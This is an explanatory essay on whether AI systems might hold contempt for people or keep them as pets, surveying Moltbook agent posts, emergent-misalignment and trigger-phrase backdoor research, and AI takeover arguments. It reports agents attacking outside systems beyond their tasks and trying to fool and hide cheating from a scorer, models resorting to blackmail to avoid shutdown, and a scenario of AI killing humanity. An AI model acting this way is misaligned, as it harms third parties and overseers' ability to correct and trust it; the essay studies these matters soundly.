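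Google told reporters that language models sometimes give nonsensical responses and acknowledged that this one broke its policies. Neither statement explains why Gemini generated the message. According to the reports, the user had asked ordinary research questions and hadn't requested abuse, so the incident is harder to dismiss than the android's joke.

A language model generates text by repeatedly choosing among likely continuations, and across millions of conversations it will occasionally produce a very unlikely reply. Reddy may have received one. A single reply can't show whether Gemini had a lasting tendency to despise people, because such a tendency would have to appear across many conversations.

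### What the agents posted on Moltbook

Moltbook, a Reddit-like discussion site for AI agents, provided far more text to examine. The entrepreneur Matt Schlicht launched it in late January 2026. People set up an agent on their own computer, usually with a program called OpenClaw, gave it a simple personality and told it to join. Within days the site had posts about machine consciousness, a religion called Crustafarianism and the overthrow of humanity.

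A Moltbook post titled "The AI Manifesto: Total Purge", by a bot named "evil", clearly expressed the contempt for humans that people fear from AI. The Standard's *AI social network Moltbook hosts 15m bots* quoted it as calling humans a failure "made of rot and greed" and AIs "the new gods".

It is much less clear who was responsible for such posts. *Moltbook, the Reddit for bots, alarms the tech world* (Huamani, 2026) reported that the security company Wiz found about 17,000 human owners behind more than 1.6 million registered agents. Gal Nagli of Wiz had told his agent to register a million users. He also found that he could post as any agent, and that nobody could check whether a post came from an agent or a person posing as one. *On Moltbook* (Schneier, 2026) quoted an *MIT Technology Review* article reporting that people posing as bots had written many of the viral comments.

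Hostile posts were also rare. *The Moltbook Files* (Brach, Beltoft and colleagues, 2026) collected 232,000 posts from the site's first 12 days and used software to classify their tone. Two-thirds were neutral and about 14% were negative. Anger was the main emotion in only 63 posts. Classifying tone could miss a calmly written manifesto, but *Agents in the Wild* (Zhang, Mei and colleagues, 2026) looked at attitudes to humans and found 21 times as much pro-human as anti-human sentiment.

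In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Li (2026) tried to work out which agents were acting on their own. OpenClaw agents wake on a schedule, typically every four hours or more, and decide whether to post. A person can prompt an agent at any time, which makes its posts less regular. Li measured regularity with the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the gaps between an agent's posts divided by the average gap. An agent that posts exactly every four hours scores 0. An agent with gaps of one, one and ten hours has the same average gap but scores above 1.

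Li treated scores below 0.5 as a sign of autonomy and scores above 1 as a sign of human influence. Of 9,838 agents with at least five posts, 15.3% were classed as autonomous and 54.8% as human-influenced. The rest were ambiguous. None of the six viral themes that Li traced, including consciousness, the religion and hostility to humans, began with a clearly autonomous agent.

The evidence that anti-human posts depended on people is weaker than it sounds. The earliest such post came from an account with a score of 0.88, in the ambiguous range. Li relied mainly on a fall in anti-human posts, from 0.43% of the total to 0.06%, after a security breach forced the site offline for 44 hours and owners had to reconnect their agents. Li concluded that the posts had depended on people, but people and agents could also have moved on to other subjects.

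Li's account of the restart is also inconsistent. Li writes that irregular, human-operated accounts returned first, but elsewhere that scheduled agents resumed before their operators did. A more basic problem is that the timing of posts doesn't show who chose the words. An agent that posts on a perfect schedule could be playing a villain on its owner's instructions, and one that posts at odd hours could be writing whatever it likes whenever its owner prompts it.

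Ethan Mollick, who studies AI at the University of Pennsylvania, gave Huamani a possible reason an agent might write such things without detailed instructions. Language models learn from Reddit posts and science-fiction stories about AI, so an agent told to post on Moltbook will produce something that looks like a Reddit comment full of AI clichés. If he is right, some of the manifestos could be written entirely by AI and still be imitations of human writing.

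### Models that became hostile after learning to write bad code

Jan Betley and colleagues found that a model could express contempt for humans even though nobody had asked for it or shown the model examples of it. They called the effect emergent misalignment, meaning broad bad behaviour that appears in a model after training on a narrow bad task. Their paper, *Emergent Misalignment*, came out in 2025, and *Nature* later published a version.

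Betley and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-4o further training on 6,000 short exchanges in which a user asked for help with code and the assistant supplied code with a security flaw, without mentioning the flaw. The exchanges contained nothing about humans, machines or who should rule. The team then asked the model open questions about other subjects, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. When asked for its thoughts on humans and AI, it sometimes answered that AIs are "inherently superior" and should enslave humans.

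On eight questions the team selected, the model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, while the original GPT-4o gave none. On a broader set that the team had fixed in advance, the rate was about 6%. The version in *Nature* reported rates of up to 50% in some models. These figures cover every kind of misaligned answer, including dangerous advice and admiration for dictators, so the share that expressed contempt for humans was lower.

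Training on secure code did not have this effect, so coding practice alone was not responsible. The team also reused the insecure code but changed the requests so that the user asked for flawed code for a computer-security class. That model showed almost no misalignment, although it had learned to write the same flaws. The implied intention seems to have made the difference, since an assistant mistreats people when it secretly gives them dangerous code, but not when it helps a teacher who asked for it.

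The team also trained a model to write insecure code only when a particular trigger phrase appeared in the request. That model gave misaligned answers only when the phrase was present, so someone who tested it without the phrase would have found nothing wrong.

A common explanation is that the model learns what sort of character it is supposed to be. Its initial training text includes many villains and many helpful people, and deceptive code is more likely to come from a villain. Miles Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found evidence for this in 2025 when they identified a pattern of internal activity in GPT-4o linked to morally dubious characters. Strengthening the pattern made an ordinary model misaligned, and weakening it made a misaligned model behave better. A small amount of further training on good examples largely reversed the misalignment.

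*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) reports that later research found emergent misalignment in more realistic training. It also describes a remedy called inoculation prompting, which works much like the computer-security class. Developers give the model an explicit context for the bad behaviour during training, so that it is less likely to behave badly elsewhere.

The Moltbook data show why such experiments need good comparisons. Brach and colleagues trained a model on AI agents' posts from Moltbook, and its score on a test of truthfulness fell from 36.6% to as low as 18.7%. Training on the same amount of material from Reddit lowered the score to about 21%, so AI authorship probably didn't cause most of the drop.

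Betley and colleagues made a much closer comparison, because they kept the flawed code and changed only the reason for writing it. Their result somewhat supports the suggestion by Sam Tucker of Open Paws that AI could pick up contempt from human writing. It also shows that the contempt can appear by accident. However, the team produced it in models they had deliberately trained to behave badly, and even those models gave mostly normal answers.

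### Do language models favour AI over people?

In *AI-AI Bias* (2024, published in *PNAS* in 2025), Walter Laurito and colleagues tested whether language models favour AI when choosing between options. They gave the models pairs of descriptions of products, scientific papers or films, one written by a person and the other by an AI. The models picked the item with the AI-written description more often than human judges did. The comparison matters because the AI's descriptions might simply have been better.

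The models were choosing between texts, though, and their choices didn't have to depend on who had written them. They may favour a style that AI systems tend to share because of similar training. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) reanalysed the data to see whether each model had an extra preference for its own writing over that of other models, and detected none. An earlier paper by Panickssery, Bowman and Feng had concluded that models do recognise and favour their own output, so the result may depend on the task.

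A preference for AI-written text could still harm people. If a company used AI to screen job applications, an applicant who wrote their own letter might lose to one who had a chatbot write it. The first applicant could remove this disadvantage by using a chatbot too, because the bias would be against human-written text, not against humans themselves.

*Utility Engineering* (2025), by Mantas Mazeika and colleagues, examined more directly how models value humans and AI. The team had models choose between many pairs of outcomes, such as saving different numbers of lives, and used the choices to calculate how much each model appeared to value each outcome. They concluded that models have coherent value systems that do more than repeat biases in their training. They reported that GPT-4o valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American, and the wellbeing of other AIs above that of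 certain humans.

These comparisons depend on an exchange rate, such as the number of lives in one group that a model treats as equal to one life in another. The team first gave each outcome a utility, a number for how strongly the model favours it, allowing for some randomness in the model's choices. Suppose the utility of saving *N* lives in a group is *a* × ln *N* + *b*, where *a* measures how much the number of lives matters and *b* how much the model favours the group. If *a* is the same for both groups, one life in group 1 is worth e^((*b*₁ − *b*₂)/*a*) lives in group 2.

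A mild preference can produce a high exchange rate. If *b*₁ is 0.5 higher than *b*₂, and the random variation in each utility has a standard deviation of 1, the model would choose one life in group 1 over one life in group 2 about 64% of the time. The exchange rate would then be 2.7 lives to one if *a* is 0.5, and 7.4 to one if *a* is 0.25, although the 64% figure is the same in both cases. A high rate could therefore mean partly that the model's choices depend little on the number of lives.

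Another problem is that a model with no real preference still has to pick one of the two outcomes, so its choice may depend on irrelevant details. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell argued in *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) that models' apparent values are unstable, because their answers change with how researchers present the question. Mazeika and colleagues reduced one source of this instability by presenting the options in both orders, but wording and format can also affect the answers.

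The preferences might affect decisions even if they are unstable. A hospital that let a model rank patients would have good reason to worry about a 64% leaning. But an answer to a hypothetical question is weak evidence that the model would sacrifice people for AI systems if it had the chance.

### What the agents that broke into outside systems were trying to do

Two investigations in 2026 examined AI agents that had caused harm outside a test. In July, OpenAI was testing agents on cybersecurity tasks when hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI let outside researchers read the agents' messages and the reasoning they wrote while working. The researchers published their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), a report from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems.

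OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them used an unauthorised message board, and roughly 700 of those joined the attack. Many had tasks that were impossible because of a mistake in the test. They looked for a way to pass anyway, and wrongly believed that an automated scorer would examine how they had reached their answers. METR concluded that the agents attacked mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

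Some agents risked failing their own task to gather information for what they called the "collective". The agents had a common interest in passing, and METR describes projects to fool the scorer but no campaign against humans. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, wrote in a summary that the agents "only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans". However, they did try to hide their cheating from the scorer.

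The agents recognised that the attack was outside their assigned tasks but joined it anyway. They gave little weight to the interests of the people whose systems they entered, which is closer to indifference than to contempt. METR's conclusions are limited because the investigators had so much material that they relied heavily on AI agents to analyse it, and METR calls those agents "often unreliable". The data also left out a small part of the activity.

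In September, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models had broken into real systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had instructions saying they had no internet access, but they did have it because someone had set up the tests incorrectly. Anthropic identified biased reasoning, in which the models played down evidence that the systems were real, and recklessness, a willingness to keep pursuing a task even if it might hurt someone.

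The models differed in how they responded to signs of harm. Anthropic replayed parts of the incidents with altered evidence. Claude Mythos 5 stopped only when given unambiguous evidence that it was on the real internet. Claude Opus 4.7 identified its target as a real company but treated the attack as allowed by the test. It attacked much less often when given clues that nobody had authorised the attack. A third model stopped as soon as it identified the systems as real, but it carried on in most replays.

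Anthropic found no sign of goals beyond the assigned task. It was studying its own products and had a reason to prefer that answer, but it also published unflattering results. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time.

Both investigations relied partly on the models' written reasoning, which can be misleading. In July, Anthropic accepted that its models had attacked real systems because they believed they were in a simulation. In September, it said it should not have made such strong claims based only on what Claude said it believed. Similarly, an agent could have a low opinion of people without expressing it in its written reasoning, and a scornful sentence there wouldn't prove that scorn caused the attack.

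### How stories about AI affect AI

A language model first learns to predict text, including novels, news stories and arguments about AI. Developers then train it to act as a helpful assistant. In situations that this later training didn't cover, it may act the way AI characters usually do in the text it learned to predict.

In one fictional test scenario, a model learned from emails that an engineer was about to shut it down and that he was having an affair. Some of Anthropic's older models resorted to blackmail, often reasoning that a shutdown would stop them from achieving their assigned goal. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) suggest that the models did so largely because they treated the scenario as the start of a dramatic story and continued it in the usual way, having probably learned what to expect of AIs from science fiction.

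They tested part of this idea by changing the AI's name in a different scenario, about sabotaging cancer research. The model misbehaved significantly more often when the AI wasn't named Claude. It seems to have relied less on the character that Anthropic had trained it to play. The result supports the general explanation but doesn't show that science fiction was the source.

In a more controlled experiment, Tice and colleagues trained several language models from scratch, changing only the text about AI. They trained one on ordinary internet text and another on the same text with most discussion of AI removed. For two more, they added millions of AI-written stories, news articles, research papers and other documents to the ordinary text. These documents showed AI systems behaving badly in one set and well in the other, and made up about 1% of the training text.

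The team then told each model that it was an AI and gave it thousands of situations, each with two options, one of them harmful. The harmful option usually helped the AI avoid shutdown, gain resources or protect its goals. The added documents covered situations like some of these but not the others.

| Text about AI in training | Harmful choices, situations covered by added documents | Harmful choices, other situations |
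|---|---|---|
| Ordinary internet text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Good examples had a far larger effect than bad ones. The documents about badly behaved AI raised the rate of harmful choices by six percentage points in the situations they covered and made no difference elsewhere. A model that guessed at random would choose the harmful option half the time, so the 9% rate shows a strong preference for the better option, but 51% doesn't show a preference for harm.

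Some of the benefit remained after the team trained the models to be helpful assistants. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on text about well-behaved AI chose the harmful option 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the one trained on ordinary text. Surprisingly, the model trained on extra documents about bad AI also ended up better than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that bad behaviour may be easier to correct if a model's training data included more examples of it. Their models were small by current standards, and they trained each version only once, so chance could explain some of the differences.

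Public warnings about AI are also part of the training text, so they might make AI slightly more dangerous, but the experiment gives little reason to stop writing them. Adding examples of AI behaving well worked much better than removing discussion of AI, and many of those examples showed an AI considering the harmful option before rejecting it. A model that had never been trained on text about AI going wrong might not recognise a harmful option when it came up.

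Kutasov and colleagues tried a similar remedy on Claude models. They generated documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave) and fictional stories about AIs that followed it. A large set of both reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19% in their test. The stories covered situations other than blackmail, and many showed an AI setting boundaries or staying calm in ordinary difficult conversations.

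Training a model on about 10,000 examples of an AI refusing to misbehave in similar dilemmas reduced misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the examples included more reasoning about ethics, the rate fell to about 3%. The team got the same improvement from a much smaller set of conversations in which the AI advised a person who faced a dilemma.

Kutasov and colleagues don't know which features of the stories mattered, and any stories about kind AIs might have worked. Their main tests covered blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime. A model could avoid all of these and still write that humans are inferior if asked.

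## Would a superintelligence have a reason to keep people as pets or amusements?

A superintelligence might want something that people provide and still have no reason to keep them. The economist David Friedman wrote in a 2008 book that humans overtaken by AI "had better hope that our new masters like pets." Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think that even an AI that liked pets might not keep humans. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and its online supplement, they argue that an AI that liked something about people could probably get more of it from a substitute that was altered or needed fewer resources. Their argument is stronger against some proposed reasons for keeping people than against others.

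### Affection, and what happened to the wolves

The most obvious reason for an AI to keep people is affection, which is why most pet owners keep animals. But intelligence can go with almost any goal, so a machine would not necessarily be fond of humans just because they made it. Gratitude is no more certain. Humans have a practical reason to be grateful, because someone who repays a favour is more likely to receive another, but a superintelligence that could do everything for itself would not need favours.

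Developers could try to train affection into an AI. Hinton suggested giving it a mother's instincts, and in *On Geoffrey Hinton, Donna Haraway’s Dog, and the Future of AI*, Piotrowska quotes his warning that otherwise "we're toast".

Today's chatbots are usually friendly, so training can produce kind behaviour. In *Won’t AIs care at least a little about humans?*, part of the supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares warn against concluding that an AI that acts nicely 95% of the time is 95% nice. It might act nicely for reasons that would stop applying once it had far more power.

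Even a superintelligence that felt real affection for humans might not save them. People who liked having wolves around bred them over thousands of years into dogs, which are tamer and in some cases have very short legs. Dogs now far outnumber wolves, and people have killed off the wolves in much of western Europe.

Mercatus Center's *The Big AI Risk We’re Not Talking About* uses the same history of wolves to argue that AI is more likely to domesticate people than to annihilate them. This is a fair objection to the view that extinction is certain, because tamed wolves have living descendants, but the comparison is less reassuring if people could end up like the wolves that were never tamed.

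An AI with advanced biotechnology could make such changes much faster, and might not need to start with people. Dineen (2026), a student summarizing the book in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies (Chapters 5 & 6)*, writes that Yudkowsky and Soares think an AI wouldn't want humans as pets because humans are flawed, presumably by the AI's standards. Humans argue, get bored and demand rights, and an AI could design a pet that did none of these things.

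Readers of the newsletter Transformer debated the objection that Yudkowsky and Soares can't convincingly explain why humans keep monkeys around. People do protect wild monkeys, and many conservationists value an animal partly because nobody has altered it. An AI with similar tastes might leave people as they are. But Yudkowsky and Soares point out that even conservationists might remove child-killing mosquitoes and agonising parasites if they could. An AI that wanted to preserve humanity would probably want to edit it too. People might welcome some edits, such as an end to cancer, but the AI would choose which ones to make.

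### The creatures in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027*, a scenario published by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues in April 2025, describes an altered substitute for humans. In the scenario, a company trains an AI called Agent-4 mainly to succeed at difficult research tasks. Agent-4 comes to want more research, knowledge and influence, and gives human preferences about as much weight as most people give those of insects.

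In the "race" ending, one of the scenario's two, the United States and China keep competing, and Agent-4's successors gradually take control of both countries' economies and armed forces. By 2029 most people have a luxurious income and astonishing entertainment, and most diseases have cures. People appear to live like well-kept pets, but the AI is only waiting until it is sure of winning. In mid-2030, when people are in the way of its factories and solar panels, it kills almost everyone with biological weapons. Drones kill the survivors, and robots scan the victims' brains and store the copies for future study or revival.

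By 2035 Earth again has humanlike inhabitants, creatures the AI has engineered to be "to humans what corgis are to wolves". They sit in office-like rooms all day, look at reports on the AI's progress and excitedly approve of everything. This satisfies some of Agent-4's drives, presumably because its training rewarded work that people approved of. If Agent-4's only goal is approval, these creatures serve it better than human overseers, who could have told it that its results were wrong or that it should stop.

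Agent-4's wish for approval comes from its history with people, but that wish doesn't protect any of them. Kokotajlo and colleagues say they aren't attached to the details of this scenario, and people stay in control in their other ending. The creatures illustrate how an AI could replace people with something it preferred, but they aren't evidence that it would.

### Would a curious AI find people interesting?

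Elon Musk founded xAI in 2023 partly on the idea that curiosity would make AI safe. He argued that an AI trying to understand the universe would spare humanity, because a universe with people is more interesting than one without them. In *Humans Are Almost Never the Most Efficient Solution*, Yudkowsky and Soares compare this with a claim by the AI pioneer Jürgen Schmidhuber, who thought an AI with a preference for simplicity would love humans because they are so good at simplifying things.

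They test this kind of argument by replacing truth and simplicity with a more neutral value, symmetry. An AI that loved symmetry might protect people because human bodies are roughly symmetrical and people make very symmetrical things, such as car wheels. But it could rearrange the same atoms into something more symmetrical than a human. Even if it had an unusual idea of symmetry that ranked humans highly, it could clone the most symmetrical person alive and store the copies using as few resources as possible, because its goal wouldn't require them to be free or happy.

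Curiosity gives an AI a somewhat better reason to leave people alone than symmetry does. A biologist can't learn how chimpanzees live in the wild by keeping them all in cages, and a curious AI might leave some people free for the same reason. But it wouldn't need eight billion of them, and some of its questions might require experiments that no ethics committee would allow. Curiosity is probably the most plausible reason an AI would create the scientific zoo in Kokotajlo's warning. The AI might close the zoo once it had learned enough or could simulate people from stored brain scans.

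An AI might also be good at research without being curious the way humans are. In *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, Yudkowsky and Soares explain that evolution gave people instincts about what is worth investigating, so they get curious about a strange squawk from the bathroom but not about why their hand is still attached to their wrist in the morning. A machine could instead calculate which investigations were likely to be useful, and stop studying people when the answers no longer helped it. Musk could reply that xAI would train its AI to value knowledge for its own sake. That would answer this objection, but the AI could still find sources of knowledge that require fewer resources than living people do.

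### People as servants and trading partners

A superintelligence might keep people because they work for it. Live Science's *We're the best servants anyone could dream of* makes this case half-jokingly, noting that people already mine rare earths and spend trillions of dollars to make AI more powerful, and are "pretty cheap too".

Animals of different species sometimes help each other. *What would power seeking misaligned AGI actually do* gives the example of gelada monkeys, which let Ethiopian wolves wander among their young. The leading explanation is that the wolves keep other predators away and the monkeys help the wolves find rodents, so the wolves have learned not to eat the young monkeys. The post also cites bees and humans as a case where both sides benefit even though one is vastly more powerful.

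Such a partnership is safe only while neither side has a better alternative. Farmers value bees because they have no cheaper way to pollinate an orchard. Similarly, a new superintelligence might need human miners, builders and engineers, as Samuel Butler's machines did, and this could protect people for some years. But in *Will AI find us useful to keep around?*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that it would eventually stop needing people. A human and an AI playing chess together already do worse than the AI alone. If a superintelligence wanted varied advice, it could design AI minds that differed from one another more than people do.

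Economists have a more careful argument for trade between unequals. Under the law of comparative advantage, two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything. Yudkowsky (2024) illustrates the law with two imaginary countries in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*.

| Country | Hours to make 10 hot dogs | Hours to make 15 buns |
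|---|---|---|
| Freedonia | 6 | 4 |
| Sylvania | 10 | 10 |

Each country wants 30 hot dogs and 30 buns. Without trade, Freedonia works 26 hours and Sylvania 50. With trade, Freedonia makes 60 buns and 15 hot dogs, while Sylvania makes 45 hot dogs and swaps 15 of them for 30 of Freedonia's buns. Freedonia then works 25 hours and Sylvania 45, so both are better off.

The example assumes that the Sylvanians will go on living in Sylvania whatever happens. Yudkowsky points out that Europeans who reached the Americas sometimes gained more by taking the inhabitants' land than by trading with them, and that horses went to glue factories once cars had replaced them. Suppose a person's work is worth $5 a day to an AI, but the land and energy that keep the person alive would earn $50 a day if robots used them. The AI would gain something by trading with the person, but it would gain more by taking the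 land and energy. The law of comparative advantage does not rule that out, so preventing it would require something else, such as an enforceable law or the AI's own values.

Useful creatures can also live very badly. Humans still have no better source of eggs than chickens, and factory farms keep hens in miserable conditions because that is cheapest. Farmers have bred some meat chickens with breasts so large that the birds can't walk. *Living with AGI*, a pseudonymous thought experiment, imagines people surviving as "tightly managed pets or biological insurance". An AI that kept people as insurance would have reason to keep them alive in case it needed them, but little reason to make them happy.

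### What would it cost to spare the Earth?

Another hope is that a superintelligence would spare people because doing so would use so few of its resources. An AI that wanted as much energy as possible might surround the Sun with solar collectors, a structure known as a Dyson sphere. Earth would then freeze unless the AI left a gap for sunlight to get through.

The size of the gap is easy to work out. Sunlight spreads out in all directions, so by the time it reaches Earth it covers a sphere with a radius *d* of about 150 million km. Earth blocks a disc of that sphere with a radius *r* of about 6,370 km. Its share of the Sun's output is the area of the disc divided by the area of the sphere:

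π*r*² / 4π*d*² = 6,370² / (4 × 150,000,000²) ≈ 0.00000000045

Earth receives about one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's light. Yudkowsky compares asking an AI to leave us that share with asking Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods billionaire, for $77 of his $170 billion. Arnault could easily afford it, but he would still need a reason to pay. An AI that left a gap in its solar collectors for Earth would have slightly less energy for its other goals. If it gave people's interests no weight, it would get nothing in return, and even a gap a thousand times smaller would be a waste.

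An AI that wanted to keep people could do so with a tiny fraction of the Sun's energy. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion bodies need about 800 gigawatts, roughly one part in 200,000 of the sunlight that reaches Earth, although growing food takes much more. Yudkowsky therefore thinks human survival depends almost entirely on what the AI wants.

Keeping humans alive might also take more resources than leaving a gap for sunlight to reach the Earth. *On Eating the Sun* describes the Sun as the most "nutritious" thing nearby, because it contains most of the mass within four light-years and an AI could use that mass and energy for computing. An AI that took the Sun apart would have to light the Earth some other way or house people elsewhere.

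It is far from certain that an AI would want so much. Yudkowsky expects at least some AIs to, because companies compete to build AI that doesn't give up on hard problems, and would replace a model that was content with one solar panel in the woods. He cites a security test in which OpenAI's o1 model had to break into a program that had failed to start. The model found another flaw in the test, started the program itself and got the answer. This is good evidence of persistence, but the task had a definite end, so we can't infer much from it about whether an AI would have unlimited ambitions. However, Yudkowsky's argument requires only one powerful AI to have them, provided that the others can't stop it.

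### Could slight kindness be enough?

The safety researcher Paul Christiano has questioned whether a superintelligence would be completely indifferent to people. Human societies spend small sums on many things they barely care about, including the survival of obscure species. An AI trained on human culture might also care slightly about the people it had overpowered. If it controlled a whole solar system, that might be enough to save them, because a billionth of the Sun's output is about twice what the Earth receives. In an online exchange with Soares, Christiano thought an AI takeover was reasonably likely to kill billions of people, but put the chance nearer 50% than 99%.

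Yudkowsky answers this kind of hope by arguing that there are too many things an AI could spend a little on. If Arnault handed out $77 at a time at random until his money ran out, he would pay for fewer than three billion things, and probably not the one you wanted. This argument is less convincing as a reply to Christiano, because humans would not be a random choice. Companies train AI on human writing and reward it for helping users, so people are among the things it is more likely to care about.

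Yudkowsky and Soares's stronger reply is that an AI would have to care about people in the right way. In the supplement, they imagine an AI that devotes a millionth or a billionth of the universe to "free people getting what they want". It might grant every wish without safeguards until somebody wished for humanity to be destroyed. It might hold people to the values of the 2020s for tens of thousands of years, or nudge their development to suit its own tastes. It might decide that all animals count as people and build a paradise for nematodes, tiny worms that are the most numerous animals. Yudkowsky and Soares offer these as illustrations, not predictions. They accept that people might one day learn to make an AI care in the right way, but not by rushing to build superintelligence.

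People would survive in several of these futures, so the reply is a better argument against expecting a good future than against Christiano's doubts about how many people would die. Yudkowsky and Soares would consider confining humanity to even a comfortable terrarium a cosmic tragedy, but someone who mainly wants their children to live might be relieved to hear that this was likely.

The AI's kindness would also have to be strong enough to stop it from killing people during the takeover. An AI might be willing to give up a billionth of its resources to keep people alive, but not to accept a 1% risk that they would switch it off or build a rival. It could then kill them while it was still vulnerable, even though keeping them alive later would have taken almost none of its resources.

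A few writers have suggested that an AI might preserve people in case it met another civilisation that cared about them. Soares allows that an AI might store scans of human brains to trade with aliens. Storing scans would take far fewer resources than keeping people alive, so here too the AI could use a substitute for living people.

### Could an AI keep people for entertainment?

An AI that kept people for entertainment would have to get something out of watching them. Humans enjoy watching animals partly because they can't tell what an animal will do next. A superintelligence might predict people well enough that they seldom surprised it. If it had something like a taste for performances, it could design performers that suited that taste better than people do.

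In *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, Soares tells a parable about an AI that kills everyone and fills galaxies with puppet shows. "Vaguely human-shaped mockeries" perform strange dances that satisfy drives the AI learned in training. The AI has no feelings, and nobody watches the shows because an audience would use up resources that could go into more of them.

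A person using AI is a more plausible captor than the AI itself. Powerful people once kept dwarfs and fools for amusement, and an obedient AI could help a dictator do the same to far more people by guarding them.

### Why some people still worry about torment

To torment people, an AI would have to keep them alive and conscious. An indifferent AI has no reason to do that, and an AI that merely despised people might prefer to be rid of them. The computer in Harlan Ellison's story tortures its captives because it has a grudge, which an AI would not have by default. Cruelty, like kindness, requires goals that refer to what people feel, and few possible goals do. Most writers on AI risk therefore consider deliberate cruelty much less likely than death through indifference.

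Conflict between AI systems could still give one of them a reason to be cruel to people. If one AI cared about people and another wanted its resources, the second could threaten to torture people unless the first gave in. It might carry out the threat to make its later threats credible. It could do this without disliking people, as long as its opponent cared about them. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group concerned with preventing extreme suffering, has studied how to make such conflicts less likely.

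A mistake in training could also reverse a good goal. In 2019 OpenAI researchers reported that a coding error had flipped the sign of a reward, so a language model learned to write the kind of text people rated worst. They fixed the error, but developers might not get the chance with a superintelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares mention a related possibility, that an AI could pick up a slight preference for every idea in its training text. It would then care roughly as much about Hell as about Heaven, unless something biased it towards the ideas people like. They doubt that AI acquires preferences so indiscriminately.

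A superintelligence could keep people in a painful world while trying to please them. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an AI that builds humans a small habitable world and satisfies all their apparent preferences, including those for spite and vengeance, which would fill that world with pain.

People who take such outcomes seriously usually agree that they are improbable, but worry about how bad they would be. If extinction had a 10% chance and lasting torment a 0.01% chance, extinction would be 1,000 times as likely. Someone who thought torment would be 10,000 times as bad as extinction should still consider it the greater risk, by a factor of ten, while someone who thought it would be only 100 times as bad should consider extinction the greater risk by the same factor. Nobody can measure these numbers, and a high enough estimate of severity would make even the most far-fetched horror outweigh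 every other risk.

The exact figures make little difference to many decisions, because refusing to build an uncontrollable superintelligence would prevent both outcomes. They could matter more when choosing how to make AI safe. A failed attempt to make an AI love people might produce one that kept them alive but treated them terribly, whereas an AI with no interest in people would have little reason to prolong their suffering. Someone who feared torment most might therefore prefer AI that does limited tasks and accepts correction, and be wary of giving it strong feelings about humans.

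## What would be wrong with being the pet of a kind AI?

A well-treated pet gets food, shelter, medical care and company without earning any of them, which is more than many people get now. An AI that ran the world well might also end hunger, cure most diseases and prevent wars. Steve Wozniak was looking forward to something like this when he said that people would want to be the family pet, and Samuel Butler, perhaps less sincerely, expected tame humans to be better off than wild ones. Whether a superintelligence would keep people at all is a separate question. This section assumes that it would, and that its kindness would be real.

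Defenders of such a life can point out that people already depend on powers they can't check. Most people couldn't say whether their central bank has set the right interest rate, and they didn't elect the officials who set it. *Digital Domination* (Hamilton, 2025) argues that the AI behind online advertising and social media already threatens people's freedom from unaccountable power. If people accept that threat in return for free videos, a little more dependence in return for perfect health might seem a good trade.

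But people can check a central bank collectively, even if few could do it alone. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, notes that anyone can compare inflation with the bank's target, and that the bank's officials must answer to legislators who can evaluate monetary policy and can be replaced by politicians. These checks work because some people outside the bank understand its job about as well as the people inside, whereas nobody outside a superintelligence would understand its job as well as it did.

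### Sparrow's argument from freedom

The philosopher Robert Sparrow argues in *Friendly AI will still be our master* (2023) that even a kind superintelligence would make people its slaves. He begins with Marvin Minsky's remark that people might become pets if they were lucky, and objects to an arrangement in which people need luck to survive.

Sparrow relies on Philip Pettit, a leading philosopher of the republican tradition. On the more familiar view, called negative liberty, people are free to do something if nobody stops them. Pettit also requires that nobody be able to stop them at will. In his example, a horse whose rider lets it go wherever it likes still isn't free, because the rider could pull on the reins at any moment.

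On Pettit's definition, one party dominates another to the extent that three conditions hold:

1. It is able to interfere with the other party.
2. It can do so arbitrarily.
3. The interference would affect choices that the other party could otherwise make.

Interference is "arbitrary" in this sense if the powerful party can choose it at will, without having to consider the interests and opinions of the people it affects. Such interference need not be random or foolish. A tax office takes people's money, but under laws that citizens can challenge and change, so a democracy that works well can tax people without dominating them.

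A superintelligence would meet all three conditions. It could interfere in almost any human choice, which is why researchers want to make it friendly. Friendliness would affect how it used that power, but it would still have the power. Sparrow compares it to a benevolent dictator, whose subjects do as they like only as long as he allows it.

One reply is that a friendly AI could ask people what they want and carry out their wishes, like a very good civil service. Sparrow sees some merit in this, but says that listening to people is not enough. A government has to take citizens' objections seriously because they can act on them and, if necessary, overthrow it. Most writers on superintelligence assume that it could defeat any human attempt to limit its power. It might grant every human petition for a thousand years, but people could do nothing if it stopped.

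Sparrow also considers an AI guaranteed never to want to harm people. He admits that this case stretches republican ideas to their limits. But he thinks people are still at the AI's mercy if it could harm them should it ever want to. They would be free only if its design made it impossible for the AI to want to act against their interests. He doubts that designers could impose such a limit on a superintelligence. He also worries that a machine with a fixed idea of what is good for people might keep that idea after they came to disagree with it.

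Pettit's eyeball test is a simple way to tell whether people are free in his sense. Free citizens can look one another in the eye, even if one is much richer, because neither has to fear or flatter the other. An employee who laughs at all the boss's jokes might fail the test. Sparrow expects people to fail it with a superintelligence. They would have good reason to pander to it, as dogs try to please whoever feeds them, and would find it hard to make plans while worrying about how it might react.

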